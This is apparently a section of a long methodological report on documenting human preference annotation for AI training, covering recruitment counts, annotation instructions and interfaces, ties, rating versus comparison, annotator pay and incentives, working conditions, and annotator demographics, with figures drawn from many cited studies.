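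The count at each stage is the least familiar item in AI, although medical trials have long reported one in the CONSORT flow diagram. It can be very short. Velutharambath and colleagues state that 401 people opened their survey, 162 completed it and 155 remained after exclusions. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* gives part of such a count: its researchers removed 151 of 972 judgments for incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour. A full version for an invented preference dataset might look like this:

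| Stage | People | Labels | Reason for the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited | 1,200 | – | – |
| Took the screening test | 500 | – | 700 did not respond |
| Passed | 200 | – | 300 scored below the pass mark |
| Started work | 180 | 30,000 | 20 never began |
| Stayed to the end | 150 | 28,000 | 30 left, and the project dropped their 2,000 labels |
| In the final data | 140 | 25,000 | 10 failed checks (1,800 labels); the project dropped 1,200 outlying labels |

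A paper that mentioned only the 140 annotators would leave out that 60% of the people who took the test failed it. If the test measured agreement with the researchers, it is the first place to look for bias. The vendor may be the only one who knows the numbers from the early stages of recruitment, so a developer should ask for them in the contract. If the vendor refuses, the developer can enter "not provided" in the table.

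## Instructions, training and the annotation interface

Once a project has its annotators, it has to tell them what to judge. "Which response is better?" is only a small part of that. The full question includes:

- the written instructions, with any definitions of words such as "helpful", which people otherwise read in different ways;
- worked examples that show which answers the researchers consider correct;
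- priority rules for conflicts, such as when the more helpful response is the less truthful one;
- training, practice tasks and feedback during the work;
- the screen: what annotators see, in what order, and which answers they can choose.

Some of the guidance annotators receive may never reach the written instructions. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) quotes OpenAI's researchers, who used a shared chat room to answer InstructGPT contractors' questions about edge cases. Each answer was in effect a new instruction that someone reading only the guidelines would not know about.

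### A documented interface

*PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) describes its annotation interface in enough detail to show how it could have shaped the labels. The 599 annotators compared messages that AI agents had drafted for a user. In one example, the user asked for an email to an aid official listing the households that needed food rations, with their family sizes and registration numbers. One response gave exactly those details, while the other added the children's malnutrition measurements, and the annotator marked the second as leaking sensitive information.

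Each annotator read the guidelines, worked through a practice example and then judged six pairs of responses. For each response, they ticked one box if it leaked sensitive information and another if it left out something relevant. They then rated each pair on a five-point scale from "Assistant A is better" to "Assistant B is better", with a tie in the middle, and explained their choice in at least 12 words.

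The interface also had a button marked "Unsure / Flag for Review". A tie means the annotator finds the responses equally good, while "unsure" means the annotator can't tell. Without the button, annotators who can't tell would have to guess or click "tie". The researchers reviewed the unsure answers and dropped them, so the remaining data probably make the task look a little easier than it was.

The screen showed an AI-written list of the information in each response only after the annotator had submitted all this. The annotator could then revise the answers. An experiment with 410 human annotators in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) suggests that the delay was sensible. The annotators matched themes to quotes from community conversations, and some of them saw a language model's suggested themes from the start. Those who saw the suggestions worked no faster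 than the others, but felt more confident and adopted so many suggestions that the overall mix of labels changed. The model then scored better when the researchers tested it against labels it had influenced.

The list in PrivacyAlign doesn't indicate a winner, and annotators see it after making a first judgment, so it should influence them less. It could still affect the final labels, and readers can measure that effect if the dataset includes both the first and the revised answers.

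The interface warned annotators if they preferred the only response they had marked as leaking, or chose a tie after marking the two responses differently. They could ignore the warning, but it would partly explain a finding that people rarely prefer a leaking response. Annotators also did not see the emails, records and memories that the agent had drawn on. Tamber and colleagues note that people therefore judged omissions largely by comparing the two responses. If both left out the same important fact, an annotator would have had little chance of noticing.

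### Asking for an opinion or asking for a rule

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish two kinds of labelling in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. In descriptive annotation, people give their own view, while in prescriptive annotation they apply a view that the researchers have written down, as when a social media company trains moderators on its content policy. Neither is better in general, but the same label means different things under each.

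Suppose 14 of 20 annotators choose the shorter of two answers. If the question was "Which do you prefer?", the best estimate is that 70% of similar people prefer the shorter answer, and a majority vote would hide the preference of the other 30%. If the instruction was "Choose the shorter answer when both are correct", the six who chose the longer one either made a mistake or thought the shorter answer was wrong, and a majority vote is a reasonable way to correct errors.

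Röttger and colleagues tested the difference on 60 people, whom they randomly divided into three groups. All three labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not:

| What the group received | Average agreement between annotators | Agreement coefficient (0 = chance, 1 = perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
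| The same criteria question with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The third group had a definition and a question about criteria, but its members agreed with each other no more than people who gave their personal opinions. A project can therefore believe that its annotators are applying a rule when they are mostly using their own judgment. The high agreement in the second group shows that people can follow detailed guidelines consistently, but not that the guidelines are right.

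InstructGPT's labels were meant to be prescriptive. OpenAI's researchers write, in a passage quoted in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, that "we are aligning to our preferences". PrivacyAlign's labels are only partly prescriptive. Its on-screen instructions tell annotators to use their own judgment about which details are sensitive, but to put privacy first when they choose between responses. The data can therefore show what people regard as sensitive, but they are a poor guide to how much privacy people would give up for a more complete message, because the instructions set that priority in advance.

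People often form an opinion only when asked, so even a descriptive label may not record a settled preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) analyzed two datasets of human feedback and found that removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The new verdicts are not necessarily better, since some of the removed annotators may have held sincere but unusual views.

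### Wording, examples and order

Even a descriptive question can influence people's answers. In *Activating the Annotator* (2026), 60 human annotators prompted to draw on their lived experience gave higher average harm ratings than a control group of 44 (3.12 against 2.78). Neither average is the correct one, but if only one of two datasets used such a prompt, a reader could mistake the prompt's effect for a difference between the annotators or between the texts they judged.

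The wording of worked examples can carry over into the data that annotators write. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) studied 14 language benchmarks that crowdworkers had helped to write. On average, 73% of the examples in a benchmark's instructions shared a pattern of words, which also appeared in about 61% of the collected items. For one set of questions about event duration, every example contained "how long", and so did 88% of the test questions.

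When Parmar and colleagues compared instructions with and without examples for two of the benchmarks, the patterns were much less common without examples, although people might ask "how long" about durations anyway. Preference annotators choose between responses instead of writing them, so they can't copy phrases in the same way, but they may plausibly learn other things from examples. If the longer answer wins in every worked example, some annotators will conclude that length matters. The study did not test this, but the possibility is a good reason to publish the examples along with the rules.

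The order of the questions and the number of screens can both affect the labels. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 people to five versions of a task in which they labelled tweets for hate speech and offensive language. All versions used the same 3,000 tweets and definitions. The share of labels marking hate speech ranged from 26.8%, when both questions were on one screen, to 33.5%, when annotators answered the hate speech question for all their tweets before starting on offensive language. Annotators who went through all their tweets once for each question marked offensive language in 59.0% of cases when that question came first and 54.4% when it came second, perhaps because they were tired by then.

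These differences also had a modest effect on the models that Kern and colleagues trained on the labels. Accuracy at recognising offensive language, averaged over offensive and other tweets, ranged from 77.2% to 80.2%, depending on which version of the task produced the training data.

The items annotators have already seen can affect how they judge later ones. An annotator for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reported that, after several highly subjective texts in a row, the next text seemed less subjective than it otherwise might have. This is one person's impression, though the paper cites similar effects in ratings of emotion, product reviews and hate speech. Showing items to each annotator in a different random order keeps the effect from consistently skewing the ratings of particular items, but adds noise. If the dataset also includes the order, readers can check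 for the effect.

### Response position

A project should also randomise which response appears first. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), which randomised the order, people chose the second response almost exactly half the time, as an unbiased group would. However, an average can hide individuals who lean in opposite directions. Claude Sonnet 4.5, as an AI annotator, chose the second response more than 60% of the time.

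Other AI annotators show larger effects. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) had four language models compare summaries of about the same relative length for 200 news articles. Each model saw every pair in both orders and had to pick a winner. Swapping the order changed the winner in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the model and the prompt layout. The models usually favoured the summary next to the article, so moving the article could reverse the bias.

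*Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) reports that an AI annotator agreed with human choices 63.0% of the time when the response that people preferred came first, and 69.3% when it came second. Reporting only the higher figure would overstate the annotator's agreement with people. For AI labels, the practical remedy is to run each comparison in both orders and report how often the answer changes. Human annotators may remember the first showing, so for them it is more realistic to randomise the position of the responses and record it with each choice.

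### Ties

The scale in HelpSteer3-Preference forces a choice, while PrivacyAlign's allows a tie. Suppose 40 of 100 people prefer response A, 30 prefer B and 30 see no difference. If the researchers drop the ties, A wins 57% of the remaining votes. If they count each tie as half a vote for each side, A gets 55%. If people can't choose a tie, A could get anything from 40% to 70%, depending on how those last 30 people vote.

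Ties are common enough for this to matter. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found a median tie rate of 11.4% across pairs of models, and 21.1% for closely matched pairs, in human votes on Chatbot Arena (now Arena). People also differ in how often they call a tie. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), individual tie rates among human annotators judging aesthetic quality ranged from 0% to 25.7%.

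Researchers disagree about whether to offer annotators a "no preference" option. *Perceptual Differences and Preferences in Speech Enhancement* (2026) offered it to human listeners, contrary to the international standard for paired comparison tests, and describes its effects as still under debate. The option helps to distinguish pairs that nobody can tell apart from pairs on which annotators disagree.

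Offering AI annotators a tie option may change their other answers, even if they rarely choose it. When Zarei and colleagues added an "equal" answer to the basic comparison, the models became less consistent across the two presentation orders in six of eight settings. One model used the new answer for only one of 1,200 pairs, yet its rate of inconsistent pairs rose from 53% to 70%. When the models judged each quality separately, adding both the "equal" option and a written analysis before the choice cut inconsistency by 44% to 65%. The researchers did not test whether this brought the models closer to human preferences. People may not react to a tie option in the same way, but the report should always list the permitted answers, including any that annotators rarely used.

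### Rating or comparing

Whether annotators rate responses or compare them can matter more than any of these details. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 51 lawyers to judge AI-written legal work for *JudgmentBench*. A language model wrote each piece, with instructions to make it excellent, good or intermediate. For some tasks the lawyers scored each piece against a detailed rubric, and for others they compared two pieces and chose the better one. The comparisons favoured the piece meant to be better 66.9% of the time, and the rubric scores did so 54.2% of the time, where chance is 50%. A comparison took a median of 1.9 minutes, and scoring one piece took a median of 4.7.

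When Yang and colleagues pooled the lawyers' judgments for each task and ranked the three levels, the gap looked much larger. The average correlation with the intended order was 0.91 for comparisons and 0.15 for rubrics. But swapping two neighbouring levels in a ranking of three lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.5, so the figures for individual judgments give a better sense of the difference.

The better pieces were usually longer, which complicates the result. The researchers had lawyers judge 300 more pairs in which they had reversed which piece was longer. On their assumptions, about two-thirds of the comparisons' advantage over chance, or about 11 of the 17 percentage points, was associated with length. This isn't necessarily a bias, since longer legal work may be better. But comparisons may have come closer to the intended order partly because length is easy to see when two pieces are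 side by side. Rubrics also show why a piece scored well, which a bare choice does not.

People use rating scales differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, the human annotators' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of each annotator's scores at either end of the five-point scale ranged from 10% to 81%. A response can therefore get a 3 from one person and a 5 from another even if both like it equally. Ratings also depend on what else is presented with the item. In the listening tests for *SAM Audio* (2025), people gave a recording a lower score when they heard it alongside a better one.

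Whether responses are rated separately or compared directly also matters for AI annotators. An AI judge in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gave both responses the same score in 59.8% of pairs when it rated them separately, but called only 3.9% of the same pairs ties when it compared them directly. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that AI judges also favour certain scores because of where they appear in the rubric. Dataset documentation should therefore state if preference pairs were derived from ratings, because direct comparisons might have produced different winners and far fewer ties.

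### Why instructions need dates

Instructions usually change during a labelling project. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (Kim, Kim and Aizawa, 2026) describes the normal process. Several people label the same documents, and the researchers examine the disagreements and revise the guidelines until agreement is good enough. If people who join later don't match the reference labels, the researchers retrain them or, preferably, revise the guidelines again.

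Suppose a project collects 1,000 judgments under its first instructions, and annotators choose the shorter answer 45% of the time. The researchers then add a rule: "If both answers are equally complete, prefer the shorter." In the next 3,000 judgments, they choose the shorter answer 65% of the time. Annotators chose the longer answer more often when they were free to decide, but the shorter answer was chosen 60% of the time over the whole dataset, so a reader might wrongly conclude that people like brevity.

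A project can number and date each version of the instructions and store the version number with every label. If researchers settle hard cases in a chat room, those rulings belong in the next version. For prescriptive tasks, *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) recommends also recording which guideline the annotator applied to each item, information that projects normally lose. If a rule later turns out to be faulty, readers can find the labels that depended on it.

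Dates are useful even if the instructions stay the same. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of writing style in research papers, one annotator called 5.6% of the passages from recent papers "annoying" in a first batch and 10.0% in a second, labelled on a different day. The rate was steady within each batch. Since people's standards can shift like this, a change in the labels after a new version of the instructions does not prove that the new wording caused it. Asking annotators to judge some of the old items again under the new instructions, mixed in with new items, would give better evidence. No study seems to have tested whether dated versions help readers, but keeping them takes little effort.

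### Full text or summary

A summary of the guidelines is easier to read and is enough for someone who only wants to know what a dataset is about, but often not for someone who wants to interpret the labels or collect more of them. The third group in the hate speech experiment received roughly what a summary would contain, a question and a short definition, and its labels were far less consistent than those of the group with full guidelines.

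Detailed instructions also matter when the annotator is a language model. In *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* (Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc, 2024), repeatedly revising the guidelines raised the agreement coefficient between AI and human labels by 0.1 to 0.5. A paper can summarize the instructions in its main text and put the complete version, with screenshots, in an appendix.

Publishing the instructions in full also lets outsiders challenge them because, as Röttger and colleagues point out, written guidelines show which view annotators were told to apply. This matters most for prescriptive data, which readers may otherwise mistake for a record of what the public wants.

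A developer might object that the instructions are a trade secret because they describe how the company wants its model to behave. This argument is stronger for private data than for a public dataset, whose labels already show much of what annotators rewarded. The instructions are also hard to keep secret when thousands of contractors have to read them. In 2021, for example, a whistleblower shared 300 pages of Facebook's guidelines for moderators. A company that withholds the full instructions can still publish the question annotators were asked, the permitted answers, the order of priorities and a description of what it left out.

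The risk that developers will game published instructions is more serious for evaluation than for training. If developers know that judges must reward citations, they can train a model to add citations even where these don't help. An evaluator can therefore wait until the evaluation is over to publish the instructions. Annotators could also cheat if they knew the hidden test questions, so a project should keep those private while it is still using them. Annotators already have the ordinary instructions, so publishing them doesn't make cheating easier.

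**Harmful examples**, such as a detailed answer about making a weapon, can be removed, but the rest of the document should still be published. Since examples can influence annotators, the published version should mark each removal and give the example's topic, the correct label and the reason for that label. A note could read, "Example removed: a request for instructions to make a weapon; the refusal is better because the other response gives usable steps."

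## Pay and working conditions

Projects should report how they paid their annotators, both because pay may change the labels and because readers may want to know whether the project treated people fairly. The second reason can justify disclosure by itself. A university might reasonably refuse to use a dataset whose annotators earned $2 an hour, even if better pay would have produced identical labels.

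### What an hour of work pays

"We paid $15 an hour" can mean several things, so it helps to distinguish:

- the advertised rate, which is what the project tells annotators they can expect to earn;
- a piece rate, which is a fixed payment per item;
- unpaid time, such as time spent finding tasks, reading instructions or training that the payment doesn't cover;
- bonuses for meeting a condition, such as enough correct answers;
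- penalties, including rejection, when a project refuses to pay for finished work;
- effective hourly pay, which is everything an annotator receives divided by all the hours the work took.

A project that pays $0.50 per comparison and expects each one to take two minutes might advertise $15 an hour. If each comparison takes four minutes, annotators earn $7.50 an hour. An annotator who also spends half an hour on unpaid training and has six of 60 comparisons rejected without pay earns $27 for four and a half hours, or $6 an hour.

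Average hourly pay can hide large differences between annotators. In *Improved Emotional Alignment of AI and Humans* (2024), 24 people rated AI-generated images in a survey that took 23.61 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of over ten minutes. The pay worked out to about £13.92 an hour. If everyone received the same sum, someone ten minutes slower than average earned less than £10 an hour, and someone ten minutes faster earned over £24. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of agreement measures, warns that flat payments can leave slow or careful annotators with very low hourly pay and encourage speed over accuracy.

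### Whether higher pay improves the labels

The evidence on how pay affects work is mixed, and nearly all of it comes from simple online tasks with correct answers. In two experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, published in 2009, Mason and Watts found that higher pay led people to do more work but not better work. People who earned more also thought their work was worth more, so they were no more motivated than those who earned less. However, paying for a completed quota produced better work for less money than an equivalent piece rate.

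Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, found an effect of pay. They had 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers proofread articles containing 20 planted spelling mistakes for base pay of $0.50. After workers accepted the task, the researchers randomly assigned them to receive no extra money, an extra $1 regardless of quality, or an extra $1 only if they found 75% of the mistakes that other workers found. Under Mechanical Turk's normal payment rules, both groups offered extra money found about 1.3 more mistakes on average than the group offered none. The conditional bonus cost less, with total pay averaging $0.97 per worker instead of $1.50.

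Ho and colleagues suggest that earlier studies missed this effect because their tasks were easy or their instructions made the required standard clear. Workers who are unsure what standard they must meet may try harder when they have more to lose.

In a real project, pay also affects who takes the job, which could change the dataset. These experiments leave out that effect. Ho and colleagues assigned people to payment groups at random because workers would otherwise have chosen the better-paid version. Mechanical Turk workers surveyed for *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023) would accept no less than $13.72 an hour on average, with a median of $12, so at least half of them would turn down a task that they knew paid $7.50. The people who accept it may have different preferences, even if pay has no effect on how carefully anyone works.

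### When bonuses help

Bonuses seem to help when extra effort can improve the answer. Ho and colleagues compared four tasks. In proofreading and spotting differences between pictures, workers who spent longer did better, and bonuses improved the results. In transcribing handwriting and accented speech, extra time had no clear relation to accuracy, and bonuses made no significant difference overall. Workers without a bonus already got 95.2% of the handwritten words right, which left little room for improvement. For speech they got only 75.4% right, so ability was probably the limit.

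By this reasoning, a bonus could improve comparisons of long technical answers, where careful checking may reveal a mistake. It should help less with choosing between two short poems once the annotator has read both.

Clear instructions can improve accuracy more than a bonus does. In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen, 2023), 307 people labelled 100 photographs of building entrances as barrier-free or not for wheelchair users. Some could earn an extra £3 if at least eight of ten randomly chosen labels were correct. People offered this bonus were right 80.1% of the time, compared with 78.2% for those who weren't, and took 27% longer per image. Detailed rules raised accuracy much more, from 74.9% with a vague standard to 85.6%.

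Pay needs a precise description, as the same paper shows. Laux and colleagues report base pay of £4.50 for a study that took 4.68 minutes on average, which is about £58 an hour. But the instructions to participants described the base rate as £4.50 per hour, which would come to about 35 pence for the study. The £3 bonus was therefore either two-thirds of the base pay or more than eight times that amount, and readers need to know which to judge how big a bonus it takes to gain two percentage points.

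The closest evidence to AI feedback work comes from a Google DeepMind study, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), which asked people on Prolific to judge whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate. One group could earn a bonus equal to its hourly rate by completing at least six ratings with 80% accuracy. On 280 sentences for which an AI fact-checker had low confidence, people without AI help were right 67.3% of the time when offered no bonus and 68.9% when offered one, a difference that chance could easily explain. On the sentences the AI fact-checker got wrong, which were also harder for people, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 67.1% when the bonus was offered. This is weak evidence because the result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049) and was one of several comparisons.

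None of these experiments tested whether pay changes preference judgments. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) paid 90 preference annotators a base sum plus a bonus for correct answers to check questions. But they compared two kinds of check question and had no group without a bonus, so their experiment can't show what effect the bonus had.

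Changes in pay during a project may also matter. *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* found that the size of a reward for good performance did not by itself affect quality or effort. But when workers did two similar tasks in a row, their effort and quality rose if the reward increased for the second task and fell if it decreased. Projects should therefore record the date of any change in pay rates, as they would for a change in the instructions.

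### When a bonus rewards agreement

Preference data usually have no correct answers, so projects may pay bonuses for agreement with other annotators instead of for accuracy. This can directly change the labels.

Suppose a project pays annotators a $0.10 bonus for matching another annotator chosen at random. An annotator who prefers response A but expects 70% of the others to prefer B can expect to earn $0.03 on average by answering honestly and $0.07 by choosing B. If enough annotators respond to this incentive, the dataset will show close agreement, but it will record what people think others prefer.

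Some evidence suggests that such incentives affect behaviour. Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011) summarises an experiment by Aaron Shaw, John Horton and Daniel Chen that compared many incentive schemes. Workers without a special incentive averaged 2.08 correct answers, and those penalised for disagreeing with others averaged almost half a correct answer more. Agreement was a useful guide to accuracy because the questions had correct answers. On matters of taste, the same penalty could suppress minority views.

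Check questions carry a milder version of this risk. Liu, Cai and colleagues used a reward model to select pairs with an apparently obvious winner for theirs. This makes careless annotators easier to spot, but an annotator with unusual tastes could lose the bonus for an honest answer. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking whether annotators are consistent with themselves instead. That allows for different tastes, but someone who always picks the longer answer without reading it would also be consistent.

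Readers can only work out such incentives if the paper gives the full payment rule. *Believing without Seeing* (2025), a study of explanations written by AI models, does so. Participants received $2 for ten items, plus $0.10 for each correct answer and minus $0.10 for each wrong one. Answering "unsure" did not change the bonus, and the bonus total could not fall below zero. Under this rule, anyone who is more than 50% confident should answer, and someone with no bonus left to lose should guess even when less confident. The number of "unsure" answers therefore probably understates how often people were unsure.

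### Time pressure and rejected work

Time limits can affect the labels as well as the pay. *Counting on Consensus* cites research suggesting that tight deadlines encourage superficial judgments and may raise agreement for the wrong reasons. In preference data, for example, hurried annotators might all choose the answer with the neater formatting. The review also reports that strict limits on viewing time reduce performance. It cites *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work* (2024), which studied such limits in image labelling as a way to make flat payments fairer. A minimum time, by contrast, is meant to prevent hurried answers. In *Believing without Seeing*, participants had to wait for the time an average adult would need to read the explanation, plus ten seconds, before answering.

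The risk of rejection puts pressure on annotators even when a project offers no bonus. On Mechanical Turk, a worker whose submission is rejected loses the payment and part of their approval rating, which can shut them out of later jobs. To test how much this matters, Ho and colleagues told half of their proofreaders that finding a single mistake would guarantee payment. Among workers with no bonus, those with the guarantee found 1.5 fewer mistakes on average than those without it.

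Workers given the guarantee were also told that very little work was enough, so this result is not a clear argument for rejecting poor work. The guarantee made no significant difference among workers offered a bonus for finding 75% of the mistakes, so a project can promise to pay for honest work and still set a clear standard. For preference data, readers need to know whether annotators could lose pay for disagreeing with an expert or the majority, because the threat may affect labels even if the project never carries it out.

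### Disturbing material

Some annotators have to read descriptions of violence or abuse so that a model can learn to avoid producing them. Laux and colleagues cite a 2023 press report that OpenAI had outsourced such labelling to workers in Kenya who earned less than $2 an hour. The main reason to disclose these conditions is fairness, since the experiments above did not test whether disturbing material changes people's judgments.

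Disturbing material could affect which labels a project collects, since people who find it upsetting are more likely to leave. If annotators may skip an item but aren't paid for it, those who most need the money have the strongest reason to label it anyway. A project with such material should report what annotators saw, whether they were warned, whether skipping reduced their pay, how many items they skipped and what support they had.

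### When a vendor sets the pay

Dataset developers may not know what annotators earned, because they paid a vendor that set the rates. The price they paid the vendor is a poor substitute for annotators' pay. If a developer pays $3 for a comparison that takes four minutes, it spends $45 per hour of labour, but the annotator could receive $30 of that or $5.

Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose partners include AI companies and civil society groups, lists questions for buyers in its *Data Enrichment Vendor Engagement Guidance* (2024). ("Data enrichment" includes labelling, cleaning data and reviewing AI outputs.) The questions cover how a vendor sets its rates, whether it has timed the work (including reading the instructions), and whether it ever withholds or delays wages. As with recruitment figures, buyers should ask before signing the contract.

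A vendor should have most of this information. Fairwork is a research project that assesses working conditions, and its *AI Principles* require employers to explain how they calculate wages and to give workers accurate pay records. If the vendor still refuses to share the information, the authors can write "The vendor did not disclose annotators' pay" and report how long the tasks took. They can also survey the annotators anonymously, if the contract allows it. A statement that the vendor "pays fairly" adds little without a figure or a definition of fair.

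Missing pay data shouldn't prevent publication, since a dataset with an acknowledged gap is still more useful than no dataset. However, the authors should not claim that the pay was fair, and readers who care about fairness can count the gap against the dataset.

### What Partnership on AI asks for

Under Partnership on AI's *Data Enrichment Sourcing Guidelines* (2022), developers should pay at least the local living wage. To set a piece rate, a developer should run a pilot, measure how long the work takes, including instructions, training and review, and divide the hourly living wage by the number of tasks a person can complete in an hour. If a comparison takes four minutes and the living wage is $12 an hour, the piece rate should be at least $0.80. The developer should keep tracking completion times and adjust the pay. It should also pay for all completed work except in cases of obvious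 abuse or fraud.

A separate reporting form, Partnership on AI's *Transparency Template* (2024), covers the basis for the pay rate, unpaid time, rejected work, the types of employment contract and support for people who see traumatic content. Partnership on AI published it as a draft for comment and, according to *Responsible AI Starts with the Data Supply Chain*, has since finalised it.

The 2024 draft covers fairness better than it covers what readers need to interpret the labels. Its questions do not explicitly cover the amount paid, the observed hourly pay or the rules for bonuses. A company could answer that it pays by the task and above a living wage without giving readers enough to check the claim or see what the payment scheme rewarded. Many of the questions, such as the share of workers employed directly, concern the whole company and belong in a company report more than in every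 dataset paper.

### Which details to report

Papers should disclose pay rates out of fairness to annotators, and doing so takes little effort. The evidence that higher pay improves labels is too mixed to justify disclosure by itself, especially for preference judgments. The case for reporting the payment scheme is stronger, because annotators can infer from a bonus or a threat of rejection which answers to give.

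| Detail | When to report it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Amount, currency and unit of pay, by country | Always | Fairness |
| Median effective hourly pay, the pay of the slowest tenth, and any unpaid time | Always | Fairness |
| Rules for bonuses, penalties and rejection, or a statement that there were none | Always | Labels and fairness |
| Share of work rejected and whether annotators could appeal | If the project could refuse payment | Labels and fairness |
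| Time limits, minimum times and speed targets | If there were any | Labels |
| Dates of changes in pay | If pay changed | Labels |
| Warnings, skipping rules and support | If the material was disturbing | Fairness and labels |
| Employment status and benefits | In company reports, or for long projects | Fairness |

Authors don't need to report individual earnings, which could expose private information. They should explain how they measured hours worked, because timing records can be wrong when people leave tasks open during breaks or read instructions elsewhere.

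Most projects can report pay and working conditions in a few sentences. An invented example might read: "Annotators in Kenya and India earned $0.80 per comparison. Median pay was $11.40 an hour, including training, and the slowest tenth earned less than $7.90. We offered no bonuses and paid for all completed work, including the 3% of labels we later removed."

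## Demographics: whose judgments the data represent

Recruitment and pay help to determine who does the judging. Readers may also want to know whether those people resemble the ones a model will serve, and papers often answer with a table of ages and genders. Such a table supports fewer conclusions than it seems to. It helps to distinguish:

- a group summary, such as "56% of the annotators were women";
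- linked attributes, which record each annotator's age group, gender or country alongside their labels;
- a representation claim, which says that the annotators match a particular population on particular characteristics.

### How the mix of annotators can reverse a result

Suppose 70% of group X and 40% of group Y prefer response A to response B. If 80% of the annotators belong to X and the rest to Y, 64% of the sample prefers A (0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 40%). If only 20% belong to X, that falls to 46%, even though the preferences within each group are the same. Most of the sample prefers B whenever X makes up less than a third of it.

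If labels are linked to annotators' attributes, a reader can correct for this by reweighting, as survey researchers do. To estimate the preference of a population split evenly between the groups, the reader counts each X label as 0.625 of a label (0.5/0.8) and each Y label as 2.5 (0.5/0.2), which gives 55% for A. Reweighting makes the estimate less precise: if 100 annotators did equal amounts of work, the weighted result is about as precise as an unweighted one from 64. Reweighting also assumes that the annotators from Y judge like other members of Y, which is doubtful if there are only three of them, and it can't correct for a group with no annotators.

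Now suppose the paper gives only a group summary: 80% of the annotators belong to X and the rest to Y, and 64% of the whole sample prefers A. Support for A could be 80% in X and zero in Y, or 55% in X and 100% in Y. In an evenly split population, support for A could be anywhere from 40% to 77.5%, so the reader can't tell which response most people would prefer. The summary is still useful to a developer whose users mostly belong to Y, because it shows that most of the annotators don't.

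Researchers can easily slip from describing their annotators to claiming that they represent a wider group. The documentation for *HPSv3* (2025), a dataset of preferences between images, reports that 56% of the annotators were female and 89% were aged 18 to 40, and concludes that the data capture "the preferences of fashion-conscious consumers". The percentages cannot show that, because the researchers would have had to define such consumers and sample them.

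A good representation claim names the population and the characteristics on which the sample matches it. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) does this for a survey of 15,000 people in five countries. Each national sample was representative by age, gender, education and region, and the American one also by race. Readers can see that the claim does not cover religion, for example. The survey also found that preferences varied widely within every country, so even a perfectly representative sample would not reveal a single national preference.

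### Evidence that groups differ

PRISM, which Movva and colleagues compared with Community Alignment, was designed to show who prefers what. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through Prolific in late 2023. Participants answered a survey about their background and what they wanted from AI, and were then asked to hold six conversations with chatbots: two about anything, two about their values and two about something controversial. Up to four models answered each opening prompt. Participants rated the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and continued with the one they rated highest. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 ratings, each linked to a participant's profile by a pseudonymous identifier.

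PRISM includes samples of 300 people from Britain and the United States, matched to census data on age, gender and ethnicity, though some skew remained. It also includes participants from smaller studies in 33 other countries. Participants as a whole are disproportionately White, Western and educated, and all speak English, so any claim to represent a population is limited to the two national samples.

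The ranking of the models depended on who rated them. Compared with the overall ranking, PaLM 2 fell four places among participants in the United States, and Mistral 7B rose seven places among those in Africa. Some of this variation is probably chance, since rankings based on random samples of 100 participants also varied a lot. Participants also wrote their own prompts, so different groups asked the models about different topics. Older people, for example, asked more about elections and travel.

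Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting 100 people choose one model for everybody. When only men chose, the US sample as a whole tended to be less satisfied than when a representative group chose. When only White people chose, average satisfaction was slightly higher even though non-White participants were worse off.

For DICES, a dataset of safety judgments, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023, *DICES Dataset*) had 123 people in the United States all judge the same 350 conversations, in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. The researchers sought equal numbers in 12 groups (three age groups crossed with four racial or ethnic groups) and kept 104 people after quality checks. In a separate part of the dataset, annotators in the United States and India judged 990 conversations.

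Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, analysed both parts. In one conversation, a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully offers to wait. Of the 25 White annotators, 36% called this unsafe, compared with 70% of the 23 Black annotators. At these rates, 43% of a group that was 80% White and 20% Black would call it unsafe, compared with 63% of a group with the opposite mix. But the researchers picked this conversation as an illustration, and with so few annotators the true gap could plausibly be from 7 to 60 percentage points. Across the whole dataset, they found that attributes often mattered in combination, such as race and gender together. Some of their findings concern Indigenous annotators, of whom there were only ten.

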